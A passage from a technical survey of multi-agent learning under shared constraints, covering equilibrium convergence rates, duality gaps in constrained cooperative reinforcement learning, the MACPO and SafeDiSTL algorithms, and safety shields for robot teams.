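While the damping lasts, it keeps total use above the limit, because the price settles where the excess equals ελ. With ε fixed at 0.1, the agents in the example would settle at a price of about 1.94 and a total use of about 12.19. The random trials can also push total use over the limit. If the central actions add up to exactly 12 and the agents are as likely to play above them as below, total use exceeds the limit in about half of the rounds. As Tatarenko and Kamgarpour acknowledged in 2018, the agents satisfy the constraint only when the algorithm has converged.

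That early version had a proof of convergence but no convergence rate for games with shared constraints. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2024) supplied the first rate, with an error bound proportional to 1/t^(4/7) after t rounds. The 2025 paper adds limits on each agent's own actions and covers agents that see only one payoff per round instead of two.

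| Payoffs seen per round | Error bound after t rounds | Rounds needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 1/t^(1/4) | about 10,000 times as many |
| Two | about 1/t^(1/2) | about 100 times as many |
| Two, equilibrium away from the edges of the agents' own action sets | 1/t^(4/7) | about 56 times as many |

With a second payoff, the agent can compare two results from the same round, which removes much of the noise from its estimate. With only one payoff per round, the bound falls so slowly that the guarantee is of little practical use, although a particular game may converge faster than the bound guarantees.

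#### What the convergence proofs assume

The 2024 and 2025 results require linear shared constraints and strong monotonicity. Let M(x) list the rates at which each agent's cost changes with its own action. Strong monotonicity means that, for some positive ν and any two joint actions x and y,

Σ (Mᵢ(x) − Mᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ ν Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Under strong monotonicity there is exactly one variational equilibrium, so the agents can't be drawn towards different ones. Roughly, the condition requires an agent's own action to affect its marginal benefit more than the others' actions do. The 12-unit example satisfies this with ν = 1, because the others' actions there have no effect on an agent's marginal benefit. The condition fails if two agents each have a marginal benefit of 6 − xᵢ − 2xⱼ, because the other's use then has twice the effect of the agent's own. These two agents have three equilibria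 even without a shared limit. In one, each uses 2 units, and in the other two, one agent uses 6 and the other uses none.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour note that the agents must also agree to run the algorithm. The agents have competing objectives, but each must subtract the charge from its payoff and update as prescribed. If nobody collects the charge, an agent does better by leaving it out, as agent 3 did when it ignored the price.

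### Limits that are not convex

Rosen's theorem doesn't apply when a mixture of two permitted joint actions can be forbidden. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example in which two agents choose efforts between 0 and 1, and the product of the efforts may not exceed 0.15. Either agent can work at full effort if the other does nothing. Halfway between these two arrangements, both work at 0.5, and the product is 0.25, which is over the limit.

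For any fixed effort by one agent, though, the other's permitted efforts form an unbroken range. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists in games of this kind. The proof requires each agent's benefit and each constraint function to be concave in that agent's own action. It also requires that, wherever a limit is reached, every agent can move away from it in some direction. The result covers cases that neither Debreu's nor Rosen's theorem does, including one where the permitted region is split in two.

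The usual existence proof lets all agents move to their best responses at once and looks for a joint action that this leaves unchanged. But simultaneous moves may break a shared limit. In the 12-unit example, agents that all start at 0 would jump to 4, 6 and 8, a total of 18. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead let the agents respond one after another, so that each takes account of the room that is left. They show that each connected piece of the permitted region can shrink continuously to a point within itself, which lets them use a fixed-point theorem that doesn't need convexity.

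An equilibrium can be hard to find even when one exists. If the region of permitted joint actions isn't convex, finding even one point in it is NP-hard in general. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore start the agents from a permitted joint action and restrict their method to potential games. In a potential game, when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly as much as that agent's benefit. The 12-unit example is a potential game, and its function is the total benefit.

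#### A barrier in place of a posted price

Each agent in this method adds a logarithmic barrier to its benefit. In the 12-unit example, agent i adjusts its use to increase

uᵢ(x) + η log(12 − Σ xⱼ),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the unused amount approaches zero, so the slope always turns the agents back before the limit. The barrier works like a price of η divided by the number of units left, the same for everyone. With η = 1, the agents come to rest at a total of about 11.54 and a price of about 2.15, for a total benefit of 51.0. With η = 0.1, total use is about 11.95. The agents thus approach the variational equilibrium from below, without a coordinator to announce a price.

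A large step could jump over a barrier, so the method takes smaller steps as the margin shrinks. At least half of the margin then remains even when all agents move at once. Every round therefore stays within the limit, which the payoff-based methods can't guarantee. The smaller steps also make the method slower. Coming within ε of an equilibrium takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared constraints. A tenfold gain in accuracy thus needs a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred. The theorem guarantees only that one of these rounds is close to an equilibrium, and that round may not be the last.

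Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method in two small simulations. One used the two agents with the limit on the product of their efforts. In the other, five agents sent traffic through a network with capacity limits of 2.7 and 7 on two links. The agents converged in both simulations and never broke a limit. These results agree with the theorem, but the simulations, like the theorem, assume that each agent knows the exact slopes of its own benefit and of the constraint. Noisy measurements, which are normal for agents that learn by trial, remain future work, as do Markov games, in which actions also change the situation that the agents face next.

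The method also works only if agents keep to the logarithmic barrier and the step sizes. A rival that cares only about its own benefit would drop the barrier and move up to the limit. Another agent's next step could then push the total over the limit, unless a separate enforcer refuses the step.

### A mediator does not make the problem easy

Agents can sometimes do better with a mediator that picks a joint action at random and privately tells each agent what to do. A traffic light does this for two cars at a crossing. If no agent can gain by departing from its advice, the plan is a correlated equilibrium. Without shared constraints, these equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and efficient algorithms exist even for many large games.

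*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that this advantage disappears when one agent's permitted choices depend on what the others do. Finding any correlated equilibrium is then PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, guaranteed by a fixed-point argument or a similar one, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them, which are called PPAD-complete. Computing a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game is also PPAD-complete.

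The proof uses constraints to undo the mediator's work. In a simplified form, two agents called left and right have exactly opposite payoffs. The constraints force left to choose each action with the same overall probability as right does. Call these common probabilities h. Left then has no permitted alternative except h itself, while right may switch to any probabilities y. Let B(z) be right's expected payoff under the mediator's plan z, and B(p, q) its payoff when left plays p and right independently plays q. Neither agent gains by departing from the plan if

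−B(z) ≥ −B(h, h) and B(z) ≥ B(h, y) for every y.

Adding the two conditions removes B(z) and leaves

B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every y.

The condition no longer depends on the mediator's plan. It requires only that h be a best response to itself, which is a condition for a Nash equilibrium. For any two-player game, there are payoffs for which h contains a Nash equilibrium of that game. An efficient method for the constrained correlated problem would therefore also solve the Nash problem. The full proof extends this to many agents and to constraints that hold only approximately.

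The 12-unit problem remains easy to handle with prices because it has a single linear limit and concave benefits. Bernasconi and colleagues' result concerns limits on each agent's own expected costs, which depend on everyone's actions, and in their construction only the left-hand agents have such limits. The theorem is also about the worst case. For a fixed number of agents and a fixed level of accuracy, there is an algorithm slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. But the problem is hard even with two agents if they have many actions and must meet the constraints closely.

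In advertising auctions, for example, many companies use automated bidders with budgets, and how fast one bidder's budget runs down depends on the others' bids. In games without such constraints, if every agent uses a learning rule that does nearly as well over time as its best fixed alternative, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. When budgets are linked like this, no efficient learning rule can guarantee that result in every game unless all PPAD problems have efficient solutions, because a computer could simulate the learners to find an equilibrium, which is a PPAD-hard problem. The auction platform can still refuse any bid that exceeds a bidder's remaining budget, even if the bidding never settles.

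## Can agents learn to respect a shared constraint?

Agents can learn to keep a shared constraint on average, but training alone does not stop them from breaking it in a particular run. Most methods penalise violations during training. With several agents, there may be no penalty size that leads them to the best permitted behaviour, even if they all work for the same reward, because agents that randomise independently can't coordinate their random choices.

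### Rewards, costs and a limit

The usual model of learning by trial is the Markov decision process. At each step t, an agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) and a limit d, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

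maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over all runs the policy may produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 counts as 1 at the first step but as 0.37 after a hundred steps, so a policy can meet the limit partly by delaying collisions.

In a constrained Markov game, several agents act at once, and the next state depends on their joint action. They may have separate rewards or, in the cooperative version, share one. Their joint policy is usually a product policy, in which each agent randomises independently. Such a policy suits robots that can't exchange messages while they act.

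The cost may belong to one agent or to the whole team. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give an example of a team cost in which several robots push one large package into an obstacle. The collision is hard to attribute to any one robot.

### Two ways to train

Lagrangian training turns the constraint into a price λ. It alternates between two updates:

policy: change π a little in the direction that raises R(π) − λC(π)

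price: new λ = max(0, λ + s × (C(π) − d)).

This is the price update for a common limit, but it uses the average cost over a batch of trial runs instead of measured use. Zheng and colleagues call these formulas an idealised template because real programs estimate both quantities from samples and often modify the updates.

Trust-region training limits how far a policy may move in one update. Data collected under the old policy is of little use for predicting how a very different one would perform, so the program searches only nearby. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies choose every action with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Within this region, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within d. Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced this method, Constrained Policy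 Optimisation, for a single agent in 2017.

### Updating one agent at a time

If all the agents in a team update at once, changes that each look like an improvement can do harm together, as in Ilin and Richtárik's example with three blocks. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, avoid this for the reward by updating the agents in turn. Their algorithm, known as MACPO, repeats five steps:

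1. The agents run their current policies and estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's average in the same state.
2. The program puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent picks the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward, provided that its predicted cost plus a margin for error stays within its limit.
4. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. Its own margin for error grows with the distance they have already moved.
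5. When all the agents have updated, they collect new runs.

The reward can't fall because the joint advantage is the sum of the first agent's advantage, the second agent's advantage given the first one's action, and so on. Each agent can add zero by keeping its old policy, so the sum is never negative when each makes its best choice. A penalty on the distance between the old and new policies accounts for the prediction error.

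For the cost, Gu and colleagues give a bound for each agent i:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν Σ Dₕ, with ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)².

Dₕ is the largest distance, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies, and A is the size of agent i's largest cost advantage. The predicted change depends only on agent i's own new policy. This bound is used to prove that, if the first joint policy meets all the limits, every later policy in the sequence also meets them and expected reward never falls.

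#### Per agent or shared?

In MACPO, each agent has its own limits, and each limit applies to a quantity that depends on the state and that agent's own action. For the 12 units shared by three agents, a designer could limit each agent's expected use to 4, which works like a quota that holds on average. A limit on total use in one step doesn't fit this form directly, because the total depends on all three agents' actions.

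Agents can still affect one another's costs through the state. Gu and colleagues mention a car that runs a red light and creates traffic that later endangers other cars. But the bound leaves out part of this effect. Suppose agent 2 alone controls a gate, and agent 1 incurs a cost whenever the gate is open. Agent 1's actions don't affect its cost, so its predicted change and A are both zero. The bound therefore implies that agent 1's cost can't rise, but it does rise if agent 2 learns to open the gate more often. So the safety theorem, as stated in 2021, doesn't hold in general when agents influence one another's future costs.

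The omission matters most when the whole team has a single cost. Suppose the expected cost is 9, the limit is 10, and two agents each plan a small change that adds 0.8. Each agent counts only its own change and predicts a cost of 9.8, so both changes pass if the margins for error are small. Together they bring the cost to about 10.6.

#### What approximation costs

Even where the bound holds, the steps it allows are tiny. With γ at 0.99 and A at 1, ν is 39,600. For an agent with one unit to spare and no predicted change in cost, the bound guarantees safety only if the distances moved by all agents add up to at most 0.000025. In their experiments, Gu and colleagues allow each agent a distance of 0.001 or 0.0065, at least 40 times as much. They also measure the average distance over the states visited, since checking every state is impractical.

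The program also uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and estimates everything from samples, so an update can break a limit. MACPO then takes a recovery step that lowers the predicted cost and ignores the reward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that updates of this kind don't guarantee that every run meets the constraint. The exact theorem wouldn't guarantee that either, because it limits only the expected cost.

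Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which replaces the explicit constraint with penalties for violating it. It builds on MAPPO, a standard method for training teams of agents without constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as easy to implement and faster on most of the difficult tasks, but not guaranteed to satisfy hard constraints.

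#### The experiments

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among several agents. In the tasks with ant-like robots, the agents had to move the robot along a corridor, and each step in which it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall incurred a cost of 1. In another task, the robot had to stay at least 9 metres from moving obstacles. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limits were 0.2, 1 or 5, depending on the robot. Whether a robot hits a wall depends on how all its joints move, so the constraints in these tasks are closer to a shared constraint than those in the theory.

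With five random seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought the cost down to zero on all nine walking tasks, and almost to zero on a task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. Three algorithms that ignored the constraint largely violated it. Meeting the constraint reduced reward, and neither constrained algorithm earned more on any task than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in turn. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, but its cost fell less steadily early in training.

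### Two agents without a shared coin

Pricing can fail even in a game with one step and nothing to learn. Suppose two agents each choose to act or wait. The team gets a reward of 1 if both act and 0 otherwise. Each agent that acts uses one unit, and expected total use may not exceed 1.

If agent 1 acts with probability p and agent 2 independently acts with probability q, the expected reward is pq and the expected use is p + q. The best they can do within the limit is p = q = 1/2, for a reward of 1/4. With a shared coin, both could act on heads and wait on tails. Expected use would still be 1, but the reward would be 1/2, because neither agent would waste a unit by acting alone.

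With a price λ on use, the agents maximise

L = pq − λ(p + q − 1).

| Joint behaviour | L at price λ | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 1 − λ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only one acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither acts | λ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Each acts with probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best value of L reaches its minimum of 1/2 at a price of 1/2. A shared coin achieves this dual value, but independent agents can get at most 1/4, so the duality gap is 1/4. At that price, "both act" and "neither acts" are equally good, and the best independent policy is only half as good as either. No other price makes that policy a best response.

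Training can therefore swing between both agents acting and neither acting. If the price starts at 0 and changes by 0.2 times the excess, both agents act in the first three rounds, while the price climbs to 0.6. Then neither acts, the price falls to 0.4, and both act again. From then on, total use alternates between 2 and 0. Smaller steps make the price swing less, but use still jumps between 2 and 0.

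Agents that adjust their probabilities gradually don't settle at the best independent policy either. Agent 1 gains from acting more often at a rate of q − λ, where q is agent 2's probability of acting and λ is the price. This rate is zero when q and λ are both 1/2. If agent 2 then acts slightly more often, agent 1 gains by doing the same, which gives agent 2 more reason to act. The price rises in response, but however fast it adjusts, the agents still move further from 1/2 over time.

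As the agents swing between both acting and neither acting, use averages 1 and the team's reward averages 1/2, as with a shared coin. To reproduce this after training, the agents would have to pick the same training round at random, which itself requires a shared coin. If each agent instead follows the average of its own past behaviour, it acts half the time, independently of the other, and the team's reward falls to 1/4. With other constraints, this can be dangerous. Two cars that take turns at a crossing never collide, but if each independently enters at random half the time, both enter in a quarter of cases.

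The shared coin keeps use within the limit only on average. If the limit were a hard constraint of 1 unit, no policy could earn any reward, because both agents have to act to earn it.

### Why the duality gap appears

Strong duality, meaning a duality gap of zero, holds for a single agent in a constrained Markov decision process under standard conditions. This is because a policy can be described by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set, so the problem is a linear program.

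With product policies, the frequencies must also satisfy, in every state,

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) × P(a₂).

When two agents choose independently, the probability that both act equals the product of their separate probabilities of acting. The policies "both act" and "neither acts" satisfy this condition, but an equal mixture of them does not, because both agents act with probability 1/2 while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The set of product policies, in which agents choose independently, is therefore not convex. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the duality gap can be positive in cooperative games and give an example in which it is 3/4. They note that no known polynomial-time algorithm solves problems with quadratic conditions of this kind.

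Without a constraint, agents lose nothing by choosing their actions independently, since some deterministic policy is optimal. The same is true for any fixed Lagrange multiplier, because the multiplier makes the constraint part of the reward. The dual value is therefore the same whether or not the agents can share a source of randomness. If they can, strong duality holds, because the team acts like a single agent choosing joint actions. Chen and colleagues prove that when the agents must randomise independently, the duality gap is exactly the extra reward that shared randomness would bring.

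If the state contains something random that every agent observes, such as the last digit of a common clock, the agents can use it to coordinate their random choices without exchanging a message. For example, two agents can both act when the digit is even and both wait when it is odd.

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, found a duality gap in a similar game. Each agent picks action 1 or action 2. The common reward is 3 if both pick action 1, 4 if both pick action 2 and 2 otherwise, and the probability that both pick action 2 may be at most 1/2. Agents that choose independently do best by each picking action 2 with probability about 0.71, which earns about 3.09, while the dual value is 3.5. At the critical Lagrange multiplier of 1, there are two deterministic best responses: both agents pick action 1, which meets the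 constraint and earns 3, or both pick action 2, which violates it. A program that solves the penalised problem may return either.

#### What the gap does to training

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Lagrangian training for cooperative teams. As the number of training rounds grows, their bound on lost reward shrinks to zero, but their bound on constraint violation keeps a term equal to twice the duality gap.

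They therefore propose an algorithm that works on the policies directly, without a Lagrange multiplier. It avoids the duality gap, but its error bound contains a different term, which vanishes only if the agents' effects on the team's values factorise in a certain way. In one example, Lagrangian training always produces policies that break the limit, while the direct method converges to the best policy; in another, the results are reversed.

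Other proofs give weaker guarantees. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) deals with limits on individual agents. It explains that such problems are generally not convex, so its method can at best reach a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement. In the two-agent example, both agents waiting at a price of 0 is such a point. Neither gains by acting a little more often on its own, so the team could remain idle for ever.

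### A conflicting claim about duality

In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) state a theorem that strong duality holds for potential games with a shared constraint. They assume a strong version of Slater's condition: each agent can bring the expected cost below the limit by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. Alatur and colleagues' game meets this condition, since either agent can reduce the cost to zero by picking action 1. But its duality gap is about 0.41, so the theorem can't be right for product policies.

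The proof wrongly assumes that the probabilities of runs that the policies can produce form a convex set. This is true if agents can share a source of randomness, such as a coin flip. Feng and colleagues adapt their argument from work by Chen, Ma and Zhou on correlated equilibria, which allows such sharing. But they define their own equilibrium in terms of product policies, in which each agent randomises independently.

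The condition does give duality for one agent at a time. If the others' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary constrained decision process and can satisfy the constraint with slack. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 2 acts with probability 1/2. Agent 1's best choice within the limit is then also to act with probability 1/2, and a Lagrange multiplier of 1/2 supports this choice with no duality gap. But with that multiplier, every probability gives agent 1 the same penalised payoff, so maximising that payoff doesn't lead it to choose 1/2.

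*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) also relies on duality holding for each robot when the others' policies are fixed. It notes that the strong condition would guarantee this, but calls it too strong for its setting because a robot can't always avoid a collision by itself if the others drive into it.

Feng and colleagues' bound on violations fails in Alatur and colleagues' game. Their algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the training rounds, and the bound implies that this policy's expected violation shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided the agents solve each round's game exactly. In Alatur and colleagues' game, agents that always find the best joint response both pick action 2 when the price is below 1 and action 1 when it is above. The price therefore hovers around 1, and the policy from a random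 round breaks the limit about half the time, however long training lasts. The proof fails because it changes a comparison price from round to round, although an earlier step requires that price to stay fixed.

### Learning without a common price

Alatur and colleagues let the agents improve one at a time, starting from a joint policy that meets the shared limit on expected cost. In each round, every agent works out its best response to the others' current policies within that limit, but only the agent with the most to gain changes its policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount, and every joint policy along the way meets the limit.

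The result is close to a Nash equilibrium but may be far from the best policy. If the two agents in the example both start by waiting, neither gains by acting alone, so their reward stays at 0. If each starts by acting with probability 1/4, one of them raises its probability to 3/4. Expected use is then 1, and they stop at a reward of 3/16, below the best possible 1/4.

When the agents don't know the game, they have to learn it from samples. If a simulator lets them try any action in any state, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε³, where ε is how much an agent may still gain by changing its policy. If they must stay within the expected-cost limit while exploring, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε⁵, and further assumptions are needed. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many samples in the first case and 100,000 times as many in the second.

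Alatur and colleagues' agents have to coordinate to decide which one changes its policy next. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) remove this requirement in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, so each agent can learn independently. According to Feng and colleagues, their method also keeps every policy it samples within the limit, provided the first policy is within it.

### Dividing the blame for a team's violation

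A team cost measures how badly the agents did together but doesn't show which of them should change. Suppose three robots push a package towards a goal, and one of them could steer it round an obstacle. If training penalises all three equally, it may discourage the two that were pushing correctly, and the team can get stuck.

Zheng and colleagues address this with a method called SafeDiSTL, which penalises a run by its worst violation, such as the deepest overlap between the package and an obstacle. Each step adds only the amount by which it exceeds the worst violation so far. If the overlap is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 in four successive steps, the penalties are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. The method then calculates how strongly each agent's action at each step affected the worst violation, including delayed effects, and divides the penalties accordingly. If the three agents' influences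 at the last step are in the proportion 4 : 1 : 1, their penalties are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. The average is still 0.3, so the division changes what each agent learns but not the team's penalty. The weight on the constraint still depends on the undivided penalty.

Under this design, after one deep collision, shallower ones in the same run add no further penalty. The calculation measures only the strength of an agent's influence, so it can penalise an agent that was reducing the violation as much as one that was causing it. It also needs a simulator whose equations the program can differentiate, or many extra simulations to estimate the derivatives.

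Zheng and colleagues compared the method with Gu and colleagues' two algorithms and with unconstrained MAPPO, using one cost for the whole team. They trained each method six times and tested each trained team from 500 starting positions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the package reached the goal, avoided all contact with obstacles, or did both.

| Obstacles | Method | Reached goal | No contact | Both |
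|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| 3 | MAPPO, no constraint | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | MACPO | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, dividing the blame made a large difference. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact more often than the unconstrained team but didn't complete the task safely any more often. With three obstacles, every method usually failed, and SafeDiSTL's small lead in safe successes is within the variation between training runs. The near-zero costs that MACPO achieved in its original tests don't carry over to every task. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the team cost from that of the new tasks and settings.

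In a second test, four agents had to pass through gaps between obstacles without losing radio contact. The group stayed connected in 54.7 per cent of runs with SafeDiSTL and 56.6 per cent with MAPPO-Lagrangian, but it reached the goal more often with SafeDiSTL.

Results were better in a traffic test, where six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a central area with a limit of about 8,786 at once. With SafeDiSTL, the area spent 0.3 per cent as much time above the limit as with unconstrained MAPPO, and vehicles completed 71 per cent as many trips. The two older algorithms reduced violations to the same level, but vehicles completed only 48 per cent (MACPO) and 43 per cent (MAPPO-Lagrangian) as many trips as with unconstrained MAPPO.

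### Violations during training and afterwards

SafeDiSTL reports results only for trained agents. It does not report how often the agents hit obstacles during the 15 million simulated steps of training. Such collisions are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real hardware can damage itself or its surroundings.

MACPO's theorem concerns training, but the experiments began with unsafe policies, so even an exact version of the algorithm would first have had to remove violations. In *Co2PO* (2026), agents that predict a hazard post a warning on a shared blackboard with their position, their intention and whether they will give way. These agents also still broke the constraint early in training, while they were learning to predict hazards, but their final policies met the cost limit when tested.

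An agent that meets a limit on average cost in tests can still violate the constraint. Even 500 test runs without a violation would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of 0.6 per cent, or six in every thousand runs. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this. If constraint costs can't be negative, their average is never below a limit of zero, so updates can raise the penalty weight but never lower it. A few early accidents can then leave the weight so high that the agents stop pursuing the task. *Solving Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control With Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that many existing algorithms train unstably when the goal is zero violation. It instead uses the epigraph form, which minimises an adjustable bound on the task's cost and makes staying within that bound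 another constraint.

*Discrete GCBF proximal policy optimization for multi-agent safe optimal control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) combines multi-agent learning with control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states and restrict actions so that the system stays inside it. Designers can also use these functions in a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions during and after training.

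## Can unsafe joint actions be blocked before they happen?

A shield can block unsafe joint actions before they happen if it has a correct model of what each action may lead to and intervenes while the agents can still avoid a violation. Such a shield protects every run, including those in which the agents are still learning, whereas training on expected penalties limits violations only on average. A ledger can shield spending with a simple check, because a program only has to compare a sum with a limit. Moving robots are harder to shield, because an action that looks harmless can make a collision several steps later unavoidable.

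### How to build a shield

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from single learning agents to teams. The construction has four steps:

1. Model the system by listing its states and, for each joint action, every state that may follow.
2. State the safety rule, which divides the states into safe and unsafe ones.
3. Compute the states from which the agents can stay safe for ever. Start with all the safe states, remove those in which every joint action may lead outside the set, and repeat until no more states drop out.
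4. At each step, permit only the joint actions that are certain to keep the system among the remaining states.

The third step is easiest to follow with a single robot driving towards a wall. At each time step, the robot can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. For each speed, the table shows the distances to the wall, in free cells, that the computation rules out.

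| Speed | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Removed in round 3 | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 | 6 |

A filter that looked only one step ahead would let the robot reach speed 4 with 5 free cells ahead. Braking to 3 and then to 2 would use up all five cells, and the next move would take the robot into the wall even if it braked again. The filter would detect the danger only when no safe action was left. The shield keeps the robot from reaching speed 4 with so few free cells, so there is always a safe action to permit.

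The model does not have to be detailed. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a rough map from satellite images may be enough to shield a team of rescue robots, which then learn the details of the terrain by trial and error. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) treats every outcome with a probability above zero as possible, so its shields don't need exact probabilities. But the model must include everything that can affect safety. For example, if the floor is wet and the robot sometimes fails to slow down, six free cells are no longer enough at speed 4.

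### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor that has room for only one. Each may go or wait, and they collide if both go. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses a game with the same structure.

| Arrangement | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Permitted joint actions |
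|---|---|---|---|
| One central shield | go or wait | go or wait, but not go if robot 1 goes | 3 |
| Separate shields, with robot 2 committed to waiting | go or wait | wait | 2 |
| Separate shields, each safe whatever the other robot does | wait | wait | 1 |

A central shield checks both robots' choices together, so it blocks only the collision. Separate shields can't do this, because each robot chooses from its own list of permitted actions and any combination of choices may occur. If the lists contain a and b actions, they permit a × b joint actions. When each robot has two possible actions, the shields can permit one, two or four joint actions, and all four would include the collision. Separate shields can therefore safely permit at most two joint actions, and only if the designer decides in advance which robot has to wait.

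The loss grows with the size of the team. If ten robots share a crossing that only one may enter, a central shield permits eleven joint actions, because either all the robots wait or any one of the ten goes. Separate shields permit only two, because no more than one robot can have "go" on its list of permitted actions. A fixed permission goes unused when the robot that holds it doesn't need to cross, just as part of a fixed quota goes unused when an agent is idle.

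If a robot's permission to enter a corridor never changes, the robot may never get through. If two robots take turns using a shared clock, both can cross, but one may have to wait for its turn even when the corridor is empty.

### Central and factored shields

The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues observes the joint state and checks the joint action. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. Agents whose choices it changes also receive a penalty, so they can learn to avoid such choices.

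The first tests used four small maps on which two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Learning from penalties alone did not reliably achieve this. On two maps, higher collision penalties led agents trained by a simple method to give up on their targets. CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider one another only where they conflict, did better but still produced collisions. The table gives averages from tests after 1,000 training episodes.

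| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

There were no collisions with either type of shield. The shields' construction guarantees this as long as the simulated world behaves as the model assumes. The step counts are more informative because they show that the central shield helped the agents find shorter routes on three of the four maps.

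Central shields become impractical as teams grow. On a floor with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

Factored shielding divides the space among several shields. In the two-agent tests, each shield covered a block of three by three cells and checked only the agents inside it. An agent that wants to cross a border requests to leave one shield and join the next. If the next shield does not admit it, the agent stays where it is, a possibility the first shield has accounted for. With this method and another learning algorithm, four agents trained for 20,000 episodes without a collision in two navigation tasks. Without shields, the same training produced about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task, the unshielded agents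 earned more reward than the shielded ones despite their collisions.

Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save computation only if few agents ever meet in the same block. The agents also have to communicate with the shields while acting.

### Shields that need no communication

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield, computed in advance from what that agent can observe. Their main test is a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 but less than 200 metres behind the one in front. The cars can slow by at most 2 metres per second each second, so a car at the top speed of 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop.

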